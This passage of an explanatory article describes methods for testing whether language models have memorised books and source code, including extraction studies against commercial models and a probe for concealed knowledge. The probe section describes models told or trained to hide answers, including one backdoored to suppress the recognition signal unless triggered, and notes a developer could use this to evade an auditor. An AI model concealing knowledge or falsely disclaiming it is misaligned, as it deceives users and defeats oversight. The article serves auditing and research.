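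With one of the methods, the models' replies shared almost no wording with the answers they were supposed to have forgotten. Yet the average score for the probability they assigned to those answers was 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests the answers were not entirely gone, though the score could also be high because some of the wording was easy to predict.

Unlearning can affect related subjects too. When Au and colleagues trained models to forget the relationship between two entities, the models sometimes also refused questions about one of those entities and a third that was not involved. A model made to unlearn one source file might likewise disclaim knowledge of other files from the same project, including memorised files that the developer had not meant to remove. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has been through unlearning, so they can't rule out this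 explanation.

### What a model can tell about its own memory

Models have some access to what they have memorised, but nobody has shown that it is reliable for long texts. The best evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, in which Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented diaries, with one to eight separate entries per writer, then asked for all of one writer's entries. To succeed, a model had to reproduce every entry exactly and stop after the last one.

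Small models tended to recall a random number of a person's diary entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models, given enough training data, learned to recall the right number, even though no single entry stated how many the person had written. Something in their weights therefore represented how much there was to recall.

This is much narrower than a general ability to report on memory. Prato and colleagues trained the models on thousands of examples of the same task, with other writers' complete diaries as the correct answers. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and the diary entries were short and artificial. Stopping at the right point during a recitation is also different from saying beforehand whether the recitation will succeed.

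It is particularly hard for a model to predict whether it can reproduce a long file. When it writes the first token of its reply, it has calculated probabilities only for that token. It may have signals that the title is familiar or that similar requests have failed, but it has not tested whether it could produce the 5,000th token of q_math.c. A confident "I have that file memorised" would be equally untested, and the model might start inventing code halfway through.

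A model that reasons before answering could do better by trying to write the opening lines first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A model that disclaims a file without trying to recall it is relying on the familiarity of the title and on habits from training. Its disclaimer rests on an actual attempt if it first drafts some of the code and finds the draft uncertain or inconsistent.

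## Testing through prompts alone

Most people who get a refusal can only send prompts and read the replies. They can learn little from a single disclaimer about q_math.c, but more by making the same request for several carefully chosen texts and comparing the replies.

### Before the first request

An investigator should record the exact model, the date and the access route (the chat app, the bare API or another company's tool). The version matters even when the product's name stays the same. Mueller and colleagues found that the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often broke off after a few words of a copyrighted book, while the November versions hardly ever did. API calls also require a record of the temperature and the maximum reply length. A limit of 1,000 tokens would cut q_math.c off long before its last line, and an investigator who had forgotten the limit might blame a filter.

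Next, the investigator should switch off web search, file access and memory. With search on, a perfect copy of q_math.c may come from a website, and a coding agent may open a copy on the user's disk. Tools can also cause failures, as when Claude Code could not download the GPL. An API call without tools avoids most of these problems. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because an earlier refusal can cause later ones.

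It is also best to choose the comparison texts and the scoring rule in advance, because a tester who decides what counts as a match after reading the replies can easily find one.

### A direct request, then a prefix

The first request should name the work and ask for it word for word, without arguing why the model should comply. The investigator sends it in perhaps ten new conversations, compares any text in the replies with a reliable copy, and sorts the replies by type.

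Mueller and colleagues sorted replies into seven types: matches longer than 160 characters, shorter matches, refusals that cited copyright, all other refusals, invented text, summaries and similar answers, and replies that did not address the question. This works well for a legal study, but it puts "I don't have that file memorised" in the same group as a refusal over violent content. A study of disclaimers of knowledge should put them in their own category.

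They also usually gave each reply only one label. If a model refuses and then recites a long passage, an investigator should record both, because the combination suggests a rule is not working properly.

The second request supplies a prefix and asks the model to continue it exactly. This helps when the model has memorised the text but has not connected it with its title. For q_math.c, the prefix should come from the middle of the file, because a prefix from the top would probably bring out the licence notice, which the model could have learned from thousands of other files. Several prefixes from different places are better than one, since a model may have memorised only some parts. The score should include only what follows the prefix, because models often repeat the prefix itself.

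In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They took the first sentence or two of a book, gave the model all but the end of that passage, and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply reproduced at least 60% of the withheld text in one unbroken run of words, they kept asking for more until the model refused, indicated that the book had ended, or had received a fixed number of requests.

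For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok, counting only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, but the researchers then showed that both also held text from the book.

All four models had therefore memorised at least part of the novel, but only two showed it in response to a plain request. An investigator who took a refusal as evidence that a model had not memorised the text would have been wrong about the other two.

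But Harry Potter is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books published before 2020, and most of their runs recovered 10% or less of the book. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, so they would probably have recovered less of an ordinary novel. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model and reported results from the settings that worked best.

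All four models are now old. The researchers warned the companies in September 2025, and three months later their full procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models may have memorised more and may also refuse more often, so the figures can't be used to predict how a current model will answer.

### Controls for a copyright rule

When a model withholds a text, the investigator needs a control text that is known to lack one possible cause of the refusal. To test whether a copyright rule is the cause, the control should be as famous as the withheld text but legally free to copy.

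Mueller and colleagues built their study around this comparison, using 20 protected and 20 public domain books, all popular and originally in English. Most of the protected books came from a list of the best-selling books of all time. For the public domain group, they also used the most downloaded titles on Project Gutenberg. They counted a book as public domain if its author had died before 1954, since European copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

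They used the same kinds of request for both groups. Some prompts asked for a first chapter, some gave the opening sentence and asked for more, and some asked for a particular scene. A smaller group tried to disguise or justify the request. The researchers counted only matches longer than 160 characters and compared the two groups with a ratio:

ratio = characters reproduced per protected book ÷ characters reproduced per public domain book

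A model that treats the two groups alike should score near 1 if it has memorised both equally well. GPT-4 scored 0.023 and Llama 2 70B scored 0.367. These scores are out of date, because the newest models in the study date from around the end of 2023, but the design is still useful. Testing all seven models cost only about $950.

The ratio can mislead unless it is read alongside the types of reply. Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.022, almost the same as GPT-4. But GPT-4 often cited copyright when it refused, while Alpaca never did and mostly produced summaries and invented text. Alpaca reproduced an average of only 4 characters per protected book and 159 per public domain book. Its ratio is probably low because its training data contained more copies of old books.

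The investigator can allow for unequal numbers of copies in the training data by choosing a control that is less famous than the target. If a model recites a little-known Victorian poem but withholds a modern poem that appears on thousands of websites, the number of copies can't explain the difference.

The rule a model follows when refusing may also differ from copyright law. GPT-3.5 had learned to be cautious about copyright and applied that caution too widely. It refused at least 35% of the requests for public domain books, and GPT-4 refused at least 18%. Someone who tested GPT-3.5 on one old novel could easily have got a refusal and wrongly concluded that copyright had nothing to do with it. Several controls are safer than one, and it is worth recording the reasons a model gives for refusing, even though they may be false.

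If the developer has published a rule, the control should be something the rule clearly allows. The Fable 5.1 prompt exempts lyrics and poems from before 1929 but not old prose, so for that model an ode by Keats is a good control for a modern poem and a page of *Pride and Prejudice* is a bad one.

To test whether a model is wrongly applying a copyright rule to q_math.c, an investigator could also ask for a file of similar length from SQLite, a widely used database program whose code is in the public domain. Suppose the model declines to print q_math.c in 18 of 20 attempts and the SQLite file in 17, but recites the Keats ode every time. A copyright rule is then an unlikely explanation. The model may be reluctant to print long files, or may not have memorised either file well. Asking for 20 lines from the middle of each file would make the requested text much closer in length to the poem.

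The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result when the target is the text under investigation and the control is a text that anyone may copy.

| | Control reproduced | Control withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Target reproduced | The model has memorised both texts, and nothing blocked either request | The model has memorised the target but perhaps not the control, or it refuses inconsistently; repeat with another control |
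| Target withheld | A rule or filter that covers the target is likely, if the model has memorised both texts about equally well | A rule against long texts, a failure of recall or a lack of memorisation could each explain this |

The bottom right result is common but mostly inconclusive. The investigator can make it less likely by starting with controls the model has almost certainly memorised, such as a Shakespeare sonnet. If the model does not reproduce even that, the problem probably lies with the request or the way the model is accessed.

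### Controls for false positives

The opposite mistake is to find memorisation where there is none. To guard against it, the investigator runs the same procedure on texts that the model cannot have memorised. Any success with those texts is a false positive, and the more often false positives occur, the weaker the evidence from a success with the real target.

The best texts for comparison are ones first published after the training cutoff. They should closely resemble the target, so a novel should be compared with a newer novel in the same genre, and q_math.c with a newer file of vector arithmetic in the same programming language. If the model's continuation of the newer file matches that file's actual text for 12 tokens at a time, 12-token matches with q_math.c are not evidence of memorisation.

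Asking for an invented title tests whether the model will make things up. The investigator could ask for "q_tensor.c from Quake III Arena", an invented name in the style of the real ones. If the model confidently produces a page of code, the fact that it also produces code for the real q_math.c is not evidence that it has memorised that file.

Invented titles also help in interpreting disclaimers. If the model replies that it doesn't have q_math.c memorised, and gives the same reply for the invented q_tensor.c, this may be a stock reply to any request for a file. If it instead replies that it knows of no q_tensor.c in the release, it at least recognises one title and not the other, but that doesn't show that it has memorised the text of q_math.c.

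### Choosing the true passage

Some models that will not recite a text may still recognise it. An investigator can test this by showing the model the true passage among altered versions and asking which one is genuine. DE-COP, a published method, uses one original passage and three paraphrases in each question. The model only has to answer with a letter, so a rule against reproducing text is unlikely to interfere.

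The altered versions must be believable. For prose, this means rewording each sentence while keeping its meaning and approximate length. For code, the investigator can rename variables, reword comments and swap lines whose order doesn't matter, as long as the program would still run. The order of the options should vary between questions, since a model may tend to choose the first. Passages from the middle of a work are better than famous ones, which the model could have learned from quotations.

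A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting each question right, so it would average 10 correct answers out of 40. It would get 18 or more in only about one in 200 such tests, so a score of 18 looks like strong evidence that the model has seen the text.

A model may do better than guessing without having memorised the text, because the paraphrases are clumsy or the genuine passage sounds more like its author. The investigator should therefore compare its score with its score on the same kind of question about texts from after the cutoff. Suppose the model picks the true passage from those texts 35% of the time, using style alone. A model with that ability and no memory of the target would get 18 or more out of 40 about once in eight tests, so a score of 18 is weak evidence of memorisation.

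A high score on a recognition test is weaker evidence of memorisation than a recitation, because the model may have seen the text often enough to find the true version familiar but not often enough to reproduce it. A model that reliably picks out the real q_math.c could therefore be right when it says it hasn't memorised the file. A low score doesn't rule out memorisation either, since the test may use the passages that the model retained least.

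### How long a match must be

The tester needs a rule for when a reply to the prefix or to a direct request counts as a match. Researchers usually give the model 50 tokens of a known text and count a match if it produces exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Requiring 50 matching tokens helps rule out coincidence, because the chance of an accidental match falls very quickly with length. Suppose a model that has never seen a text guesses each next word correctly one time in four. It will match five words in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, but 37 words (about 50 tokens) only about once in 10²² attempts. Predictability varies in real text, and lists or standard legal wording can be predictable for much longer. An investigator should therefore also check whether a 50-token match is distinctive.

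Ordinary writing contains many short matches with existing text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave chat models everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a film review, and searched a large collection of web pages for passages that matched the replies. Almost every reply contained a run of 30 characters that was already online. Only about 2.5% of replies contained a run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

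People writing on similar subjects also produced matches, though fewer and usually shorter ones. Aerni and colleagues then asked the models to write news articles about events before and after their training cutoffs. The share of text in matches of at least 50 characters was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation evidently contributed. But the share for the later events was still more than half as high, even though the models could not have been trained on reports of them, so false positives are common at a length of 50 characters.

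Aerni and colleagues equate 50 tokens with 150 to 200 characters. Mueller and colleagues' threshold of 160 characters falls within that range, but they took it from a German law on platforms for user-generated content, which presumes under certain conditions that short extracts are lawful. They also cite earlier work on newspaper articles that found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters.

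Requiring identical text would miss some real recitations, because editions differ. Mueller and colleagues therefore allowed a single word to be different, missing or added if the two words before it matched. This raised the number of matches over 160 characters by 52.5%, from 20,811 to 31,747. The researchers read the most doubtful matches and judged them all genuine, with differences such as British and American spelling. Allowing two wrong words in a row produced false matches.

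For each attempt, the investigator should record the longest match beyond the prompt and the share of the text that long matches cover. The report should also give the total number of attempts, because presenting the best of 100 without mentioning the other 99 makes a rare success look routine. The score should exclude any wording that the prompt supplied, as Aerni and colleagues did with phrases that their models could have copied from the request.

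### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A disagreement from 2026 shows how much these choices matter. In March, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In this study, the examples taught the models to turn plot summaries into full passages in an author's style.

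The researchers then gave each model summaries of passages from books that were not among the examples. They collected 100 outputs for each passage and marked every word of the book that was part of a run of at least five words matching any output. The share of marked words was the book's coverage score. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone produced high scores for books by more than 30 other authors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised these books during pretraining and that fine-tuning had led them to reproduce the text.

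Cooper, who had also worked on the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, objected to the coverage score after people considering copyright lawsuits asked about using the paper as evidence. One objection was that the score counts matches as short as five words, far below the usual 37, and adding up thousands of matches does not help if many are coincidences. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

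In the paper's results for Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, DeepSeek had a coverage score of 38.9%, but its longest match in one output was only 18 words. For Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, GPT-4o scored 60.8% and produced a match of 225 words, along with more than 100 others longer than 20 words. The GPT-4o result is good evidence of memorisation, while the DeepSeek result could be mostly chance and good imitation.

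Cooper also argued that the prompts could leak the text. Each summary was about half as long as the passage and kept its characters and the order of its sentences. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five or more words that appeared in both the prompt and the match, but a model can reuse words without copying five in a row. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the sentence.

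The third objection was the lack of a negative control, meaning a run of the whole procedure on books the models could not have seen. Liu and colleagues did test models they had fine-tuned on artificial stories, and described the result as almost no extraction. But GPT-4o's coverage score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after this training, while its longest match in a single output stayed at 18 words.

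The version of the paper dated 9 September 2026 does not cite Cooper's critique, but it includes relevant checks. To measure how much text matches by chance, Liu and colleagues compared 30 books with unrelated books and found an average coverage of 0.9%. Average coverage was 11.1% when they compared the 30 books with outputs the models had written for unrelated books. In the main experiments, it was 35.2% when the models had trained on the same author and 48.5% when they had trained on Murakami and been tested on other authors.

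These checks are good evidence against the claim that chance alone explains the scores. They don't rule out leaks, because those outputs came from summaries of a different book, which could not have supplied the wording of the book being scored.

Liu and colleagues examined leaks separately. For 73,170 combinations of passage and model, they compared the length of the longest match with how much of the passage's wording and content the summary contained. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship, so leaks probably did not cause the long matches. Cooper also regards a match of 200 words as effectively impossible to assemble from a summary. Cooper's concern was about short matches, which this test leaves out. On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in its passage, which is plenty of material for short matches.

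The three models' close agreement on which books had high scores is also ambiguous evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute it to shared training data, but all three models received the same summaries, so leaks would also make their scores agree. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads tended to have higher scores, which is harder to explain by leaks. One would expect this pattern if the models had seen more copies or quotations of popular books.

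Gemini's blocked replies support the same conclusion. Gemini often returned only the stop code RECITATION and the title of a book, such as *The Hunger Games* or *Twilight*. The prompts contained summaries rather than the books' own text, so the filter probably blocked output that was close to the original. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books for comparison, though a filter could use a more compact record of their wording.

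The paper therefore makes a strong case that the models had memorised long passages, including one of more than 460 words, but it does not establish how much of each book they had memorised. Repeating the fine-tuning, summaries and scoring on books published after the models' training cutoffs, as Cooper proposes, would help to settle this. If those books scored around 15%, memorisation would be the obvious explanation for most of the 38.9% for *Normal People*. If they scored around 35%, the *Normal People* result would be almost no evidence of memorisation, but the 225 words from *Never Let Me Go* would be as convincing as before.

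## Testing with token probabilities and internal states

The tests described so far all depend on what the model writes. With an open model such as Llama, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can instead feed in the true text of q_math.c and measure the probability the model gives each token. A refusal can't block this test, because the model writes no reply. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run it.

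### Scoring a text without asking for it

To score a known text, the investigator's program records the probability the model gave each true next token, then adds that token to the context even if the model ranked it 500th. The passage only has to go through the model once.

The usual test supplies a 50-token prefix and scores the next 50 tokens. Multiplying their probabilities together gives q, the chance that the model would produce that suffix exactly. If the investigator then let the model write, a single try would miss the suffix with probability 1 − q, and n independent tries would all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once is therefore:

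1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This measure comes from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Researchers had mostly checked whether a model reproduced a passage in one try with greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues asked how many tries a user would need for a chosen chance of success. For a 95% chance, the number is:

n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − q)

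| Probabilities of the 50 tokens | q | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 for every token | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.90 for every token | 0.005 | About 580 |
| 0.01 for the first token, 0.98 for the rest | 0.004 | About 800 |

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage of code a probability of 0.90, ten attempts in a row to reproduce the passage will all fail 95% of the time. They could also all fail when the model has memorised the code but training has made it likely to open with "I don't". Someone who saw only the replies could hardly tell these two cases apart. The probabilities of the code's tokens distinguish them easily, because in the second case the first token is improbable and the other 49 are nearly certain, while in the first case every token lowers the passage's probability a little.

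A high q shows that the model can continue the text from a given place, but the model may still be unable to reach that place from the file's name. When it predicts the 40th token of the suffix, for example, it has already received the prefix and 39 correct tokens.

Hayes and colleagues tested the formula by having Pythia 6.9B write 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the success rates matched the predictions. They also found that greedy decoding misses a lot of memorised text. In one passage, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens, then ranked the next correct token second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of writing the whole suffix, so a user would need about six tries on average.

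Pythia's training data included emails from the energy company Enron. In a test on 10,000 of them, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while random sampling extracted about 9% given enough tries. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.1% and 16%. A single failed request at temperature zero is therefore poor evidence that a model's disclaimer is true.

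The decoding setting also affects q. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with k set to 40, so each token was drawn from only the 40 most probable. If the model ranks one correct token 41st, the whole suffix gets a probability of zero, even if the other 49 tokens were nearly certain. Zero is correct for a product that samples this way, but an investigator who wants to know what the weights contain should also calculate q without the cut-off.

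An investigator can map which parts of a source file a model has memorised by repeating the test every few characters, as Cooper and colleagues did with whole books. For q_math.c, the map would show whether the model has memorised only the licence notice and the inverse square root routine, or the rest of the code too.

### Counting near-copies

Exact scoring can badly underestimate how much a model has memorised. If a model has memorised one of the altered versions of q_math.c, it could give the original a very low probability even though it can write almost the same code.

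Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extended the calculation to near-copies. They count a suffix as a near-copy if adding, removing or replacing at most five tokens would turn it into the original. They want to calculate the total probability of all such suffixes.

Nobody can calculate that sum directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it by at most two token replacements. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation. An investigator would need about 100,000 samples per passage to reliably estimate a probability of one in 1,000.

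Their method uses beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and tries the model's 40 most probable next tokens after each one. At the end, it discards the results that differ too much from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This takes about as much compute as generating 20 ordinary samples. Because the search drops some near-copies, the total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces one, and a total of zero does not rule out memorisation.

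For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of writing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of writing a near-copy. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the novel passed the one-in-1,000 probability threshold only when near-copies counted. The model could not produce the exact text of 1,289 of these under the sampling rule. The differences were often trivial, such as a space after a dash in a passage with a 78% chance of a near-copy.

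Cooper and colleagues tested whether a looser definition of extraction, which counts near-copies, lets in more coincidental matches. They used Wikipedia articles and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Counting near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the rate for articles written after the training cutoff stayed close to zero, which suggests that few of the added matches were coincidences.

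A limit of five edits in 50 tokens may still be too strict for code. Re-indenting every line could exceed that limit, even though a programmer would call the two files identical. The investigator should therefore score several published versions of q_math.c as well as the original.

### How high a score has to be

A probability of 0.005 for an exact 50-token suffix is extremely high for text that was not in a model's training data. As in tests through prompts, the investigator needs controls, here to find out what probability such text typically gets.

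In their work on extractable memorisation, Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test. They score N passages that the model cannot have memorised, then count how many score at least as high as the passage under investigation:

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose an investigator scores 99 passages from newer files of vector arithmetic, and a passage from q_math.c outscores them all. The p-value is 1/100. If the controls are comparable, a passage the model had not seen would do this well only about once in 100 tests. A stronger claim needs more controls. The number of passages tested also matters, because 200 unseen passages would produce about two false positives at this level.

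Short suffixes are much less reliable. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia articles from its training data, it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases. The false-positive rate, measured on newer articles, was 1.8%, about a quarter as high. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one false positive came from text that the model had probably seen.

For books, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the control, comparing *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the series. The later novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's 1845 poem "The Raven", which Llama had surely seen, so they removed the quotations before setting the threshold. Leaving them in would have made *The Hunger Games* look less memorised.

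A model can memorise much more of a book than a user can practically extract. By this method, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel is in passages that a user could expect to see word for word within 100,000 tries per passage, or 18.7% if near-copies count. Llama could therefore correctly reply that it can't recite most of the book, but not that it hasn't memorised most of it.

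An investigator can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to a text and to a paraphrase of it. When Wei and colleagues trained their Hubble models, they inserted one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases into the training data, then checked which sentence in each pair the trained model assigned a higher probability. The models began to favour the inserted wording after about four copies. This resembles the multiple-choice test described earlier, but the model doesn't have to answer a question. The result came from many pairs, so one pair would prove little.

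### Comparing a chat model with other models

Post-training can greatly reduce how much memorised text a model produces. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained base version of Llama 3.1 70B with the chat version on nine books from Project Gutenberg. They supplied 500 tokens at a time and measured how closely the model's next 30 matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model's typical score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* was a perfect 1, and it did well on four other books. The chat version scored little better than noise on all nine.

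They then gave the chat version a small amount of extra training on passages from 43 other books. Its typical score for *Alice* rose to about 0.9, and its scores for four of the other eight books rose noticeably. Scores for the remaining four stayed low. Two of these were almost unread, and Project Gutenberg had added the other two after Llama's training cutoff. Because the extra training included none of the nine books, the chat version must have kept much of the text in its weights while failing to produce it.

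Part of the initial drop may have come from how the researchers ran the test. They gave the base model only the book's text, but put the chat version's prompt inside a conversation with an instruction to recall its training data. An investigator should therefore score a chat model both ways. If q_math.c scores well as bare text but poorly after a user's request for it, the conversation has triggered a different reply. If it scores poorly both ways, post-training may have changed the continuation itself, or the model may not have memorised the file.

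Testing the base model as well helps separate those two explanations. A high score in the base model and a low one in the chat version would suggest that post-training has suppressed the text. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama 3.1 405B, and fine-tuning recovered most of the text. Low scores in both versions make it more likely that the model never memorised the text, provided the prefixes were long enough and the investigator used the right edition.

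This comparison isn't possible when a developer releases only the chat version. It is also hard to predict how much a particular kind of post-training will change the scores. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that little research exists on how reinforcement learning affects memorised text.

Comparing the suspect model with one that has not memorised the text helps to distinguish memorised passages from ones that are easy to guess. If both models assign a passage high probability, it may just be predictable. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares the predictions of Llama 3.1 70B with those of a much smaller model, TinyComma 1.8B, token by token. The size of the difference reliably indicated which passages Llama had memorised and TinyComma had not.

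A larger model also predicts unfamiliar text better, which could widen the gap even without memorisation. The study therefore included story prompts from Reddit that neither model should have memorised. A comparison model for q_math.c may be hard to find, because most models that are good at code have probably seen the inverse square root routine.

### The Probe of Internal Recognition

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write a text. Another kind of test looks for signs that the model recognises a correct answer even while giving a wrong one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) introduced such a test, the Probe of Internal Recognition.

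The idea comes from a police method called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones, and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one. Dingeto applies this to a model's internal state:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide the answer. In one test, ten questions were enough.
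2. Show the model each question with its options, and record its internal state at the last token of every option.
3. For each question, subtract the average state for the wrong options, or decoys, from the state for the right one. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is a direction that tends to separate right options from decoys.
4. For a new question, measure how far each option's state lies along that direction. This is the option's recognition score, and the probe picks the option with the highest score.

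In symbols, if xⱼ is the internal state for option j and w is the direction, then:

recognition score of option j = xⱼ · w

Suppose the question is which company developed Quake III Arena, and the options are id Software, Valve, Epic Games and Ubisoft. The model answers "Valve", but "id Software" gets by far the highest recognition score. That suggests the model could identify the right answer but gave another. If no option scores well above the others, the model probably couldn't identify the right answer.

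Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer questions wrongly. The probe picked the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 when the models knew it and 0.28 to 0.40 when they didn't, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. The probe also worked on a version of Gemma 2 9B that Dingeto had trained to withhold answers, with an accuracy of 0.85, and on two versions that other researchers had modified, with accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90.

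To test whether this signal influences the answer or is only a by-product, Dingeto added the direction to Gemma's internal state at the tokens of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size. The model therefore appears to use the signal, although adding the direction usually didn't change its answer.

### Telling concealment from erasure

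Dingeto defines knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can still bring out the answer without changing the weights, and as erased if no such trigger can.

Unlearning produced a very different result from concealment. When Dingeto applied one unlearning method to Gemma, the probe's accuracy on the removed subjects fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. In a version that unlearned only cybersecurity, accuracy on that subject fell to 0.34. It also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, so the method had also weakened recognition in subjects it was supposed to leave alone. In another model, Zephyr 7B, a second method lowered biology accuracy only from 0.91 to 0.51, which suggests partial removal.

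A low score therefore fits a sincere "I don't know" better than a concealed answer. But it doesn't show why the model lacks the knowledge, because the probe can't distinguish erased facts from facts the model never learned. Nor does it show that erased knowledge is permanently lost. Dingeto cites several studies in which light retraining restored much of what unlearning had seemed to remove, so the weights must have kept useful information in a form that the probe could not detect.

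The probe is also less reliable for single answers than its overall accuracy suggests. Dingeto built a detector that compares the option the model chose with the option that had the highest recognition score. Given one concealed answer and one that the model didn't know, this detector would pick out the concealed one about 72% of the time for the Gemma version Dingeto trained. A detector that used only the model's outputs reached about 65%, and chance would give 50%. For the versions from other researchers, the internal detector reached 89% and 85%. The internal detector also needs a copy of the model from before the modification, which outsiders may not have.

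Training can defeat the probe as well. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma to answer well after a trigger and, without the trigger, to answer badly and remove the recognition signal. Without the trigger, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.34, barely above the 0.31 for unknown questions, though the model could still answer 71% of questions correctly with the trigger. A developer could do the same to hide a model's knowledge from an auditor, so the probe is more useful for models that nobody has trained to evade it.

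### From short answers to a book or source file

Dingeto tested short factual answers, which are much easier to probe than a chapter or a source file. Most of the tests were multiple-choice. In the one test without ready-made options, the probe chose among the model's own answers to trivia questions and picked the right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance.

In a dispute over q_math.c, an investigator could replace the answers with one true passage and several altered versions that would run equally well. Researchers would first have to show that the probe can tell true passages from altered ones when the model has memorised the text, and that it does no better than chance on passages published after the training cutoff. Otherwise, the probe might be responding to neater code or more natural prose.

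They would also need to show how recognition relates to reproduction, since a model may recognise a text that it can't reproduce. Wei and colleagues' Hubble models would suit this well, because the researchers know how many copies of each inserted text the training data contained.

The refusals would also have to be realistic. Dingeto's models gave wrong answers because of an instruction or special training. A chat model that declines to print a long file might have a quite different internal state. Researchers could take an open model known to have memorised a file, train it to disclaim that file, and see whether the probe still finds the true passages. They should run the same test on a model that has memorised a file but doesn't connect it with its title, since that model would be mistaken rather than concealing anything.

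The test would also have to cover the whole work. If the probe recognised the inverse square root routine, that would be little evidence about the other functions in q_math.c. The investigator would need to choose passages from throughout the file before seeing any scores, and to report error rates for the complete procedure.

Even then, a recognition score might not settle a copyright case. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract it fairly easily. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. If ease of extraction is the test, the extraction probability and the number of tries matter more than the recognition score. A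 passage with a one in three chance of appearing would be strong evidence of a copy, while one that needed a billion billion tries might not count at all, even if the model had clearly memorised it.

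## Known code: licensed source, benchmark solutions and canary strings

Most of these tests compare a model's output with a known text, which is harder with code than with prose. Two programmers can independently write nearly the same lines, and someone who copies code can disguise it so thoroughly that hardly a line matches the original.

### Why code is hard to compare

Suppose a model writes a replacement for q_math.c that shares many lines with the original. Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Other files in the game call the functions in q_math.c by name and pass them values in a fixed order, so any replacement has to keep those names and that order. There are also only a few sensible ways to add up three coordinates in C.

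Other copies share very little text with the original. A programmer can rename every variable, delete the comments and rearrange the steps without changing what the program does. Researchers distinguish four types of copied code: copies that differ only in spacing and comments, copies with renamed identifiers, copies with some changed statements, and programs that do the same thing in quite different code. A search for 50 identical tokens easily finds the first type but hardly ever finds the last.

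The inverse square root routine appears in the original Quake III release, in games built on it, and in many unrelated projects whose owners may have attached other licences, with or without the right to do so. A model that reproduces the routine has memorised it, but the output rarely shows which copy the model learned from. An unusual comment found in only one version would be better evidence of the source.

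### Copying what the code does

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied copied code that a text comparison misses. They count a function as functionally memorised if a model's version behaves like the original but has different text, and a similar model that was not trained on the function fails to reproduce that behaviour.

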